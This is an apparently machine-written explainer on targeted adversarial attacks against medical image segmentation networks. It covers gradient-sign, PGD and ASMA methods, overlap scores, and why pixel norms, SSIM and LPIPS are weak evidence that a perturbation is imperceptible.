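# How visible are targeted adversarial perturbations in medical image segmentation?

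## What the attack does and what "imperceptible" can mean

Medical image segmentation means marking which pixels of a scan belong to an organ, a tumour or some other structure. *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent neural networks process a whole three-dimensional scan within seconds and match experts at outlining tumours and organs, although their performance often drops on scans from other institutions.

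A targeted adversarial attack on a segmentation network changes the scan slightly so that the network outlines a region the attacker chose. One motive is fraud. For example, a healthcare provider could manipulate an automated diagnosis to obtain higher insurance payments. Researchers usually describe the change as imperceptible, but that word can refer to several different claims, and evidence for one may not establish the others.

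### Masks and overlap scores

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) lists diagnosis, treatment planning and monitoring over time as the purposes of automatically outlining a thyroid nodule on ultrasound. A clinician monitoring a nodule can compare the area inside the outline from one visit to the next to see whether the nodule has grown.

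The network outputs a mask that labels each pixel, here 1 for nodule and 0 for background. Two scores measure how well a mask agrees with another one, such as a radiologist's. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels marked in both masks divided by the number marked in at least one. Dice is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two marked areas. Both scores run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

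Suppose the image has 100 × 100 pixels. The radiologist marks 400 of them as nodule, the network also marks 400, and 300 are in both masks. Together the masks cover 500 pixels, so IoU is 300/500 = 0.60, and Dice is 600/800 = 0.75. For any single pair of masks, IoU equals Dice/(2 − Dice) (*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics*, 2021), so either score determines the other.

Plain pixel accuracy would be a poor substitute because background fills most of a typical medical image. The two masks above agree on 9,800 of 10,000 pixels (98%), and an empty mask that misses the nodule altogether would still score 96%. Müller, Soto-Rey and Kramer (2022) strongly advise against accuracy for this reason in *Towards a Guideline for Evaluation Metrics in Medical Image Segmentation*.

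Studies of targeted attacks use the same scores but compare the network's output with the target mask, the false mask that the attacker wants, so a high IoU means a successful attack. Say the attacker wants the nodule to look smaller and picks a target of 100 pixels inside the true 400. If the network outlined the nodule perfectly before the attack, its IoU with the target was already 100/400 = 0.25. If it marks 105 pixels after the attack, 95 of them in the target, the IoU rises to 95/110, or about 0.86. The starting IoU matters when interpreting any reported result, because a target close to the true outline can score high even before the attack.

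### Kinds of attack

The perturbation δ is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the attacked image and the original image x, so the network receives x + δ. An untargeted attack only tries to make the output wrong, while a targeted attack aims at one chosen output. For a network that sorts photographs into classes, that output is a single label. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an attacker who succeeds only if the network labels a cat as a dog. In segmentation, the attacker has to change the labels of many pixels and keep the rest as they are.

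In *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) say they made the first targeted attack of this kind on medical images. They wanted to control the shape because an attack that merely makes pixels wrong leaves an odd outline in the output, which can reveal the tampering even when nobody can see anything wrong with the image.

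Attackers also differ in what they know about the network. In a white-box attack, they have its architecture and weights and can compute how the output responds to each pixel. In a black-box attack, they have neither, so they must either query the network and study its outputs or design the perturbation on a substitute network and hope it also works on the target. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), adds a grey-box case, where the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. *Adversarial Heart Attack* (Bortsova, Dubost and colleagues, 2021) notes that white-box access may be unrealistic for closed-source products. A white-box experiment is therefore best read as a test of how small a change can suffice for a very well-informed attacker, and other attackers may need a larger one.

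### Two ways to pose the problem

The attacker wants the model's output to be close to the target mask and the altered image to be close to the original. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attack methods, treats this as a single problem with two competing objectives and sorts attacks into two families by how they handle the trade-off.

One family looks for the smallest change that yields the target:

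minimise ‖δ‖ such that the network's mask for x + δ equals the target mask

Here ‖δ‖ is some measure of the perturbation's size. Ozbulak and colleagues used L2, the Euclidean length. The search often ends with a mask that is close to the target but doesn't match it at every pixel, so a result needs to include both the size of the perturbation and the IoU.

The other family fixes a noise limit, ε, and gets as close to the target as it can:

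minimise the disagreement between the network's mask for x + δ and the target mask, such that no pixel changes by more than ε

The largest single-pixel change is called the L∞ norm, so this condition is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) describes both versions and explains that researchers often choose a limit because the exact minimum is hard to find, since deep networks respond non-linearly to a great many pixels.

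The choice of attack affects what a study can show about visibility. A smallest-change attack gives the amount of change used for each image, and some images need much more than others. An attack with a noise limit measures success under the same limit for every image, so we don't know whether a lower limit would have been enough.

### The gradient-sign step and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest method for working within a noise limit. It needs a loss J(x, m), a number that measures how far the network's output for image x disagrees with a mask m. (Bortsova and colleagues used the negative of the IoU.) The gradient of this loss, written ∇J, shows for every pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower the disagreement, and how steeply. The method discards the steepness and keeps the sign. For a targeted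 attack, with m as the target mask, the step is

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇J(x, m))

The attack makes each pixel brighter or darker by exactly ε, whichever moves the output closer to the target. The untargeted version uses a plus sign and the correct mask, which moves the output away from that mask.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, which multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results, to explain how such faint changes can have a large effect. With 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and a change of ε = 0.01 to each pixel, the output moves by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10 if every change pushes the sum in the same direction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move it by about 0.1. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesize that they are linear enough for changes to accumulate in the same way. Two perturbations with the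 same largest pixel change can therefore differ a hundredfold in their effect, so tests with random noise are a poor guide to how a network responds to attacks.

A single step relies on the gradient at the original image, which soon goes out of date as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many shorter steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

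xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ − α · sign(∇J(xₜ, m)) ), starting from x₀ = x

The step length is α, and the clip operation keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. Bortsova and colleagues took 100 steps with α = ε/20, so a pixel that moved in the same direction at every step would reach the limit at the twentieth step and stay there. Without clipping, it would end up 5ε from its original value. They also tried the single-step version, but the resulting masks did not resemble the targets.

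PGD in this form does not minimize the perturbation. It uses the full range that the limit ε allows, so the choice of ε largely determines how much the image changes.

### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

In much of the literature, "imperceptible" is defined by a formula. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, define ε as the "maximum allowed perturbation bound for imperceptibility". In this sense, a change is imperceptible if some measure of distance between the original and altered images stays below a chosen number. A calculation is enough to establish this, and for an attack with a noise limit it is true by construction.

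We can draw conclusions about human vision from the distance only if someone has shown that it tracks what people see, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to the eye but a large one by any of the usual pixel distances. Images at the same L2 distance from an original can also look dramatically different from one another. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study of the whole family of pixel distances that includes L2 and L∞, as well as structural similarity and a distance based on a neural network's internal features. None of them fitted human judgements of what counts as a small change. Mądry and colleagues had left better notions of perceptual similarity to future research.

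A stronger claim is that people cannot tell the attacked image from the original even when they can see both. Gilmer and colleagues call such a change an indistinguishable perturbation. Supporting this claim requires an observer study in which people try to pick out the altered image in each pair, and researchers compare their accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes such a test with 30 pairs of face photographs at each noise limit. Volunteers performed at chance level when the limit was 4/255 of the intensity range and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255.

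Results like these apply to the conditions of the test. Gilmer and colleagues stress that detection depends on how long observers may look and how motivated they are to find a difference. A score near chance from a small group also doesn't rule out a modest ability to detect the perturbation. Many papers instead rely on researchers inspecting their own images. This is much weaker evidence, because the observers are few and already know the answer, and there is no guessing rate to compare the result with.

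The third claim is that the image will not look suspicious to a reader who never sees the original. Gilmer and colleagues call this a non-suspicious input. This seems the closest of the three to clinical practice, because a radiologist may have last year's scan of the same patient but will not normally have an untouched copy of today's. Faint grain that stands out beside a clean original might pass for ordinary image noise on its own. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would strictly need indistinguishable changes and found no compelling case, although less visible changes would often help.

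To support a claim that a perturbation is imperceptible, a study has to mix altered and unaltered images and show them one at a time, preferably to people who read such images professionally. It must also count false alarms, because an observer who calls every image suspicious will catch every attack. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people judged whether images were perturbed. They did poorly at the smallest perturbation limits, identified most perturbed images from 4/255 upwards, and exceeded 80% at 8/255. However, Guo and colleagues illustrate their survey with a photograph of a robin attacked at 4/255 and call the change imperceptible to humans.

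These detection rates are higher than those for the pairs of faces, although one would expect detection to be harder without the original. The pictures and the attacks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a limit found safe or unsafe in one study cannot be assumed to hold in another. The participants also knew to look for perturbations, so a clinician looking for disease might miss more.

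Balli and colleagues also require that the human reading of the image stay the same. This condition is easily confused with imperceptibility, but a radiologist might notice some grain and still outline exactly the same nodule. Evidence for it would come from readers who score or outline the original and perturbed images without knowing which is which. The condition matters for interpreting an attack because, if the perturbation changed what an expert would outline, the network's new mask might not be a mistake.

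### The trade-off curve

Changing an image more usually makes an attack more successful. The trade-off curve shows the best success a method can reach at each level of change. For classifiers, success is the share of images for which the attack works within a given limit on change. A segmentation attack can partly succeed, so the vertical axis can show the average IoU with the target mask or the share of images whose IoU passes a threshold.

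The whole curve matters because a higher noise limit can improve an attack's results without any improvement in the method. Suppose method A reaches an average IoU of 0.60 at a noise limit of 2/255, 0.80 at 4/255 and 0.95 at 8/255. These gains are movement along one curve, since A does better by changing the image more. If method B reaches 0.95 at 4/255, it has shifted the curve, at least at that point, because it matches A's best result at half the noise limit. But if a paper compared B at 4/255 only with A at 2/255, readers could not tell how much of the gain came from the method and how much from the higher limit.

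Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, show that the ranking of defended classifiers by how well they withstand attack can depend heavily on the chosen limit, ε. When they varied ε under L∞, all 10 of their models for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, moved by at least two places. They also stress that any measured curve is an estimate, because a successful attack proves only that its amount of change is enough, and a better attack may need less. Their "attack frontier" therefore uses, for each image, the smallest successful change found by any method in a large pool.

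Differences in computing effort can also produce an apparent shift. Cinà and colleagues gave all attacks the same maximum number of passes through the network, because earlier comparisons had often favoured whichever method ran longest. Even so, different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results. Both groups studied classifiers of everyday photographs, but the same precautions apply to segmentation.

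The horizontal axis needs to be chosen as carefully as the vertical one. It usually shows a mathematical distance between the original and altered images, and a method that shifts the curve under L∞ may not shift it under L2 or a measure of structural similarity. Plotting how often observers detect the change would measure visibility directly, but would require separate curves for observers who see the original and those who do not.

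## How the change to an image is calculated

Papers on adversarial attacks measure the size of a perturbation in several ways. L2, L∞, root-mean-square error (RMSE) and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depend only on how much each pixel changes. The structural similarity index (SSIM) also accounts for the surrounding image, and learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares how a neural network responds to the original and altered images. All six require the original, so they are mainly relevant to whether people could tell the two images apart.

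### Pixel distances

Suppose an image contains N values (one per pixel if it is grey, three if it is in colour) and the attack changes the i-th value by δᵢ. Then

L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_N²)

L∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

RMSE = L2 / √N

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(R / RMSE), in decibels

R is the length of the intensity scale, which is 1 for images with values from 0 to 1 and 255 for ordinary 8-bit images. On the 0 to 1 scale, L∞ and RMSE range from 0 to 1 and L2 ranges from 0 to √N, with lower values meaning the images are more alike. Higher PSNR means the images are more alike, and it ranges from 0 dB when every pixel flips between black and white to infinity when the images are identical. Halving the RMSE adds about 6 dB to the PSNR. *Deep Image Prior for photoacoustic tomography can mitigate limited-view artifacts* (2026) gives a theoretical range for PSNR that includes negative values, but these occur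 only when the RMSE is larger than R. PSNR is RMSE on another scale, so reporting both adds no evidence beyond reporting one.

The table shows four ways to change a greyscale image of 100 × 100 pixels, and illustrates what these formulas leave out. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and every pixel in the original image is mid-grey (0.5) except one, which is black. The SSIM columns use 11 × 11 pixel windows with equal weights, as explained below.

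| Change | L2 | L∞ | PSNR | Average SSIM | Lowest SSIM in any window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.01 to every pixel | 1 | 0.01 | 40 dB | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Add or subtract 0.01 in a checkerboard pattern | 1 | 0.01 | 40 dB | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Add 0.1 to a block of 100 pixels | 1 | 0.1 | 40 dB | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| Add 1.0 to the black pixel | 1 | 1 | 40 dB | 0.98 | −0.64 |

L2 is 1 in all three cases because 10,000 × 0.01², 100 × 0.1² and 1 × 1² all equal 1. The RMSE is therefore 1/100 = 0.01, and the PSNR is 20 · log₁₀(1/0.01) = 40 dB. But the changes look very different. One brightens the whole image by about 2.5 of the 255 steps on an 8-bit scale, and another turns a single black pixel white. L2, RMSE and PSNR do not measure how the change is distributed over the image.

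L∞ separates the uniform shift from the block and the dot. However, it depends only on the pixel that changes most, so it would still be 1 if the attacker turned half the image from black to white. It is also the same for the uniform shift and the checkerboard. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this matters for real attacks. An attack that pushes many pixels to the noise limit can leave visible colour speckle. When Dai and colleagues added a penalty against this to several attacks on photograph classifiers, LPIPS improved by 17% on average at an unchanged limit of 16/255, with no loss of attack success.

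### SSIM

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, introduced SSIM on the hypothesis that human vision is adapted to extract structure from a scene. The index compares the same small window in the original image, A, and the altered image, B:

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average intensity in the window, σ² is the variance and σ_AB is the covariance between the two images. The left-hand factor compares brightness, and the right-hand one compares contrast and structure together. The constants C₁ = (0.01R)² and C₂ = (0.03R)² prevent division by numbers close to zero. Wang and colleagues move an 11 × 11 window across the image one pixel at a time, giving more weight to pixels near its centre, and average the results. Identical images score 1. Scores can fall almost to −1 when a pattern reverses, which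 is why the windows around the dot in the example score −0.64.

The uniform shift does not change the variances or the covariance, so the contrast and structure factor is exactly 1. Only the brightness factor falls, to 1 − 0.01²/(0.5² + 0.51² + 0.0001), or 0.9998. Where a window lies half on the block, the original has no variance and the altered image has a variance of 0.0025, so the contrast and structure factor drops to 0.0009/(0.0025 + 0.0009), or about 0.26. In textured tissue with a standard deviation of 0.1, the factor at the same edge would be about 0.89. Wang and colleagues intended this difference, because existing contrast makes added contrast harder to see.

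The checkerboard is closer to what a gradient-sign attack produces. On the flat background its SSIM is 0.90, against 0.9998 for a uniform shift with the same L2 and L∞, but it isn't clear that people would notice it more. *Understanding SSIM* (2020), a mathematical critique of the index, compares two copies of a photograph with opposite checkerboard patterns of 6 grey levels. SSIM rates the copies as very dissimilar, with negative scores in many places, although the paper's authors saw little or no difference. They didn't run an observer study, but their own inspection suggests that SSIM can overstate the visibility of very fine grain.

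SSIM is also much more sensitive to changes in dark areas than in bright ones. Adding 0.01 to an entirely black image lowers the score to 0.5, while brightening a flat area from 0.8 to 0.9, a change ten times as large, still scores 0.993. *Understanding SSIM* demonstrates the same effect with pairs of flat grey images, some of which look almost identical but score badly, while others look plainly different but score well. It also reports that people generally take a score of 0.99 or more to mean that two images are indistinguishable, but the brightened area shows that this is unsafe. The sensitivity near black matters for medical scans because many have a large dark background.

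A more basic problem is that SSIM was designed to predict quality, and a visible change need not lower quality. Wang and colleagues distorted a photograph of a boat in several ways, each with a mean squared error of 210 on the 0 to 255 scale, equivalent to a PSNR of about 25 dB. SSIM was 0.990 for a uniform brightness shift, 0.917 for stretched contrast, 0.775 for scattered black and white pixels and 0.705 for blur. They wrote that the stretched contrast was easy to see, but they rated its quality as high because almost all the original information could be recovered. In their main test, viewers rated 344 compressed versions of 29 photographs from "Bad" to "Excellent". The test did not measure whether viewers could tell the compressed version from the original. An attack paper that cites a high SSIM as proof of imperceptibility is therefore using the index for a purpose this test did not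 validate.

Images with the same PSNR can have very different SSIM scores. Starting from a noisy 100 × 100 image, Wang and colleagues searched for the highest and lowest SSIM possible at a fixed mean squared error and reached 0.93 and −0.54. But for many ordinary distortions, the two measures are closely related. *Understanding SSIM* cites a comparison in which a version of SSIM without the constants tracked the local mean squared error, with an R² of between 0.93 and 1 (1 being a perfect fit). Good scores on both measures are therefore weaker evidence that two images are similar than they appear.

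### LPIPS

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, proposed comparing images through the internal responses of a neural network trained on another task, such as sorting photographs into classes. Each layer l of the network produces a grid of H × W positions, with a list of numbers (one per channel) at each position. LPIPS rescales each list to length 1, subtracts the list for one image from the list for the other, multiplies each channel by a learned weight and squares the length of the result. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers:

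LPIPS = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_{h,w} ‖ w_l ⊙ (ŷ_l,hw − ŷ⁰_l,hw) ‖²

The symbols ŷ and ŷ⁰ stand for the rescaled responses to the two images, and ⊙ means channel-by-channel multiplication. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean the images are less alike. Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity and quality metrics for MR image-to-image translation*, list a range of 0 to 1, but the formula does not cap the score at 1, and *Deep Image Prior for photoacoustic tomography* gives no upper limit. Some papers report LPIPS as a similarity, with higher scores meaning more alike, so comparing results requires checking which direction each paper uses.

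Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 human judgements through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw a patch of 64 × 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and took about three seconds to choose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, compression, small shifts and the typical errors of image-processing networks. To set the channel weights, the researchers kept the network fixed and used 151,400 of these comparisons with two judgements each, all on patches from ordinary photographs.

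In the tests, people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Even before calibration, the three networks trained to classify photographs agreed with people 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for L2 and 63.1% for SSIM. LPIPS is a real improvement over these older measures, but only by a few percentage points.

Choosing the closer of two visibly distorted patches is also a different task from noticing a faint change. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which participants saw two patches for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether they were the same. Measures that did well on the original task tended to do well on this one too (a correlation of 0.93). *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS correlated well with how easily people perceived several kinds of adversarial change in photographs.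 But in the behavioural study in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, plain distances between network features fitted human judgements poorly. The best match was the 3-norm, a pixel distance between L2 and L∞ that adds up the cubes of the changes and takes the cube root, though it still left considerable variation unexplained.

Because of the rescaling, LPIPS ignores the overall strength of the network's response at each position. It also misses anything the network doesn't respond to. A network trained on photographs may have learned little about the textures of ultrasound or MRI, and *M3-Score* (2026), which evaluates generated radiology images, warns that LPIPS inherits the biases of its training photographs. LPIPS is also a neural network that an attacker can fool. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) looked for imperceptible perturbations that would reverse which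 of two images a learned measure rates as closer to a third, and often found them. The score also depends on which network is used, so it is hard to interpret unless the paper names the network.

### Intensity scales

Researchers store the same image on different scales, and the noise limit has to change with the scale. The scale from −1 to 1 is twice as long as the one from 0 to 1, so every limit doubles:

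| Limit on the 0 to 255 scale | Limit on the 0 to 1 scale | Limit on the −1 to 1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0039 | 0.0078 |
| 2 | 0.0078 | 0.0157 |
| 4 | 0.0157 | 0.0314 |
| 8 | 0.0314 | 0.0627 |
| 16 | 0.0627 | 0.1255 |

If a paper reports a limit of 0.03 without naming the scale, the limit could be about 8 grey levels (on a 0 to 1 scale) or about 4 (on a −1 to 1 scale). L2 and RMSE change by the same factors as the limit when the scale changes. PSNR stays the same as long as R changes too, but leaving R at 1 on the −1 to 1 scale gives a value 6 dB too low.

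The error can be much larger with medical files. Suppose a scanner produces values from 0 to 4,095 and the software saves them in a 16-bit file, which can hold values up to 65,535. Taking R from the file format instead of the scanner's range raises the PSNR by 24 dB, so 40 dB becomes 64 dB for the same pair of images. Dohmen and colleagues advise setting R to at least the combined range of the two images. If R comes from only one of them, the PSNR can depend on which image the researcher treats as the reference.

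Wang and colleagues defined SSIM for non-negative values, so scaling images from −1 to 1 creates a further problem. Mid-grey becomes 0 on this scale, where the brightness factor behaves as it does near black. The uniform shift in the example becomes 0.02, and SSIM over the flat background falls from 0.9998 to 0.5, even with R correctly set to 2.

Stretching each image separately, so that its darkest pixel becomes 0 and its brightest becomes 1, can completely change the comparison. *ReDiff* (2026), a study of synthetic MRI, normalises its images this way and notes that this removes any overall difference in brightness before scoring. In the example, stretching would erase the uniform shift but exaggerate the change involving the dot. The grey background is the brightest part of the original and the darkest part of the altered image, so it would become 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and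 the PSNR would drop from 40 dB to 0 dB. The effect would be much milder in a real scan, which has many dark and bright pixels, but it is safer to calculate the distance before any separate normalisation.

### Image size and local changes

L2 adds up changes without dividing by the number of pixels, so it grows with the image. Adding 0.01 to every pixel gives an L2 of 1 for a 100 × 100 image, 5.12 for a 512 × 512 image and 51.2 for a volume of 100 such slices. An L2 of 1 therefore means an average change (RMSE) of 0.01 in the 100 × 100 image but only about 0.002 in the 512 × 512 one. Raw L2 values from two papers can be compared only if the images have the same number of values. Dividing L2 by √N, where N is the number of values, gives the RMSE, which can be compared across image sizes.

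Not every paper gives enough information to calculate the change to an image. Ozbulak and colleagues described an average L2 of 3.88 for skin images as a modification of less than 1%, but did not give the image dimensions or show the calculation. If they meant an RMSE below 0.01, each image must contain more than about 150,000 values, roughly the number in a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

RMSE has the opposite weakness, because dividing by the number of pixels dilutes a local change. The 10 × 10 block in the example has a PSNR of 20 dB over the block alone and 40 dB over the 100 × 100 image. The same block would look no different in a 512 × 512 slice, but the PSNR would be 54 dB over that slice and 74 dB over 100 slices if the other 99 were unchanged.

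Averaging SSIM over windows has a similar effect. Windows at the edge of the block score as low as 0.26, but only 400 of the 8,100 window positions touch it, so the average is 0.97 for the small image and would be 0.999 for the 512 × 512 slice. Breger, Biguri and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality*, illustrate the danger with an MRI scan. They changed its contrast or brightness, added noise, compressed it or cut a hole in it, and adjusted the changes to give the same PSNR. SSIM and LPIPS also failed to single out the hole, even though it destroyed all the information in that part of the scan. *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (2025), a review of work on photographs of the back of the eye, also warns that SSIM may not be sensitive enough to local alterations that matter medically.

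Empty background makes the dilution worse. If the body fills a quarter of the image and the attack doesn't change the surrounding air, including the air raises the PSNR by 6 dB. *Synthetic MRI from radiotherapy planning CT images for Head‐and‐Neck Cancer* avoids this by calculating its measures only inside the body. For a segmentation attack, it would also help to report the distance separately around the true and target outlines, where a clinician is most likely to look, and to include a map of SSIM scores or the lowest window score. The average is fairly representative for a gradient-sign attack, which changes nearly every pixel, but an attack that minimises L2 can concentrate its changes in a small area.

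### Whether a small norm means that images look alike

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small norm (L2, L∞ or a similar distance) is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike, contrary to the common assumption that a small norm means an imperceptible change. In their view, some pairs of images look alike despite a large norm, and others look different despite a small one.

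They also argue that a small norm isn't necessary for two images to look alike. Like Gilmer and colleagues, they point to slightly rotated or shifted photographs. In two examples of 32 × 32 pixels, the picture still looked much the same, but the L2 norm of the change was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and at least one value changed by 0.87 or more on a scale of 0 to 1. A limit on the norm would therefore miss some attacks that people would find hard to see.

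Sharif and colleagues argue that closeness by a norm is not sufficient for two images to look alike to people. They ran three online experiments with 399 participants in total. Each person saw 25 small images and chose a label for each from ten options. One group saw unaltered images, and another saw ordinary adversarial examples. A third group saw images that were about as close to the originals by the chosen norm as the ordinary adversarial examples, but were designed to mislead people as well as the network.

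| Norm and images | Correct on unaltered images | Correct on ordinary attacks | Correct on images designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (number of pixels changed), under 5% on average; handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 = 6; colour photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ = 0.1; colour photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

One of the researchers edited the digit images by hand. Changing a few well-placed pixels can turn one digit into another, while an ordinary attack that changes slightly more pixels can leave the digit legible. For the photographs, the researchers raised SSIM to keep the ordinary attacks close to the originals and lowered it to make the misleading versions. The experiments therefore also show that SSIM captures information that the norms do not.

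SSIM was not a reliable substitute, however. Sharif and colleagues found a score of only 0.36 between a photograph of a horse and a slightly rotated copy, but 0.95 between a portrait and a version with another person's face swapped in. Adding uniform noise to the original portrait gave 0.87, so the noisy copy scored as less similar to the original than the face swap did.

The argument against sufficiency is convincing in principle, because people who name different objects must be seeing different things. It applies less to faint perturbations in medical scans. An L2 of 6 is very large for a thumbnail. Spread over 3,072 values, it gives an RMSE of 0.108 and a PSNR of about 19 dB, whereas in a 512 × 512 grey scan it would give an RMSE of 0.012 and a PSNR of about 39 dB. The L∞ limit of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower thresholds might make it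 impossible to mislead people, although some attacks on the network might then fail too.

Sharif and colleagues' test also measured only whether people still recognised the object, not whether they could see the perturbation. Participants labelled 89% of the ordinary L2 attacks correctly, not significantly less than for the unaltered images, so the researchers concluded that 6 was a reasonable limit on the L2 distance. They acknowledge that the test doesn't show whether a perturbation is invisible, and recommend testing perturbations on people as well as calculating distances.

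## Experiments with no fixed limit on the change: skin lesions and optic discs

The Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack (ASMA), which Ozbulak and colleagues published in 2019, sets no limit on how much a pixel may change. It alters the image in small steps until the network's mask is close to the target, and the researchers measured the perturbation afterwards. They tested the attack on photographs of skin lesions and of the optic disc, the bright area at the back of the eye where the optic nerve leaves.

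### How the attack works

For each pixel, a segmentation network calculates a score for every class (here background and foreground), and the class with the highest score becomes the pixel's label. Ozbulak and colleagues developed their attack in three versions, all of which repeat the same kind of step:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + α · Pₙ

Here xₙ is the image after n steps, Pₙ is the direction of the change and α is the step size. The simplest version uses a static mask:

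Pₙ = ∇ₓ Σᵢ s(xₙ, i, mᵢ)

The attacker wants label mᵢ at pixel i, and s(xₙ, i, mᵢ) is the network's current score for that label. Summing these scores over all pixels and taking the gradient gives the change to the image that raises the total fastest.

The static mask has a weakness, which is that the sum includes pixels that already have the target label. Suppose the network marks 400 pixels of a 100 × 100 image as lesion, and the target is 400 entirely different pixels. Only 800 pixels need a new label. The other 9,200 are background in both masks but make up 92% of the terms in the sum, so much of the change may go into raising the network's confidence in labels it already gives.

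The adaptive mask uses the same sum but leaves out every pixel that currently has its target label. In the example, the sum starts with 800 terms and shrinks to 40 once all but 40 pixels have switched. A pixel that changes back to a wrong label re-enters the sum. If every pixel has its target label, no terms remain and the image stops changing.

The shrinking sum makes the step size hard to choose. Ozbulak and colleagues found that a small fixed α brought the attack to a halt, while a large one produced large perturbations. The full attack therefore increases the step size as the network's mask approaches the target:

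αₙ = β · IoU(target mask, current mask) + τ

They set τ to 10⁻⁷ and tried three values of β, the largest being 10⁻⁵. With the largest β, α is 10⁻⁷ when the two masks do not overlap. When the predicted mask still misses 20 target pixels and wrongly includes 20 others, the IoU is 380/420, or 0.90, and α is about 90 times as large as at the start.

### What keeps the change small

Ozbulak and colleagues aimed to minimise the L2 norm of the perturbation, but their published update only raises the scores of the target labels. It has no L2 term to keep pixels close to their original values.

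The change stays small even without a fixed limit because the search starts from the original image and takes very short steps. Each step follows the raw gradient, which, for a short enough step, raises the total score more than any other step of the same L2 size. Among equally short steps measured by L∞, the gradient-sign step raises the score most. The adaptive mask also excludes pixels that already have their target label, so the search makes no further changes to relabel them.

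None of this guarantees the smallest possible L2. The search can take an indirect path, and once it reaches the target it doesn't look for a smaller perturbation that would work as well.

Later descriptions of ASMA don't always match the published update. *Multiclass ASMA vs Targeted PGD Attack in Image Segmentation* (Vo, Xie and Patel, 2022) says that ASMA minimises L2 by gradient descent, and an attack library indexed by Ecosyste.ms lists it as a "minimal" L2 attack. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) calls it a penalty method, which would mean that it minimises L2 and the mask error together, and says that fixing the penalty weight at 1 leads to large perturbations. The update contains no such penalty, but the paper's broader criticism still applies, because the attack has no way to balance the size of the change against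 the accuracy of the mask.

### Results on 1,000 examples

Ozbulak and colleagues ran white-box attacks on two U-Nets, one for skin images from a 2016 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) and one for eye images from a glaucoma dataset. A U-Net is a widely used network for medical segmentation that condenses an image into coarse features and then rebuilds a mask at full resolution. The researchers mention that their altered images also worked on other models, but they give no figures.

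The target for each attack was a mask chosen at random from those of other images in the dataset, so it had a realistic shape. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) also takes target masks from other images, but uses them to find altered networks that produce plausible alternative outlines, and leaves the image unchanged.

The table gives averages and standard deviations over 1,000 adversarial examples, with pixel values from 0 to 1. IoU and pixel accuracy compare the network's output with the target mask.

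| Images | Version of the attack | L2 | L∞ | IoU | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optic discs | Static mask | 4.60 ± 1.76 | 0.22 ± 0.09 | 47% ± 18% | 94% ± 2% |
| Optic discs | Adaptive mask | 2.82 ± 1.29 | 0.17 ± 0.09 | 94% ± 7% | 99% ± 1% |
| Optic discs | Adaptive mask and growing step (ASMA) | 2.47 ± 1.05 | 0.17 ± 0.09 | 97% ± 2% | 99% ± 1% |
| Skin lesions | Static mask | 11.76 ± 4.11 | 0.24 ± 0.05 | 43% ± 15% | 88% ± 2% |
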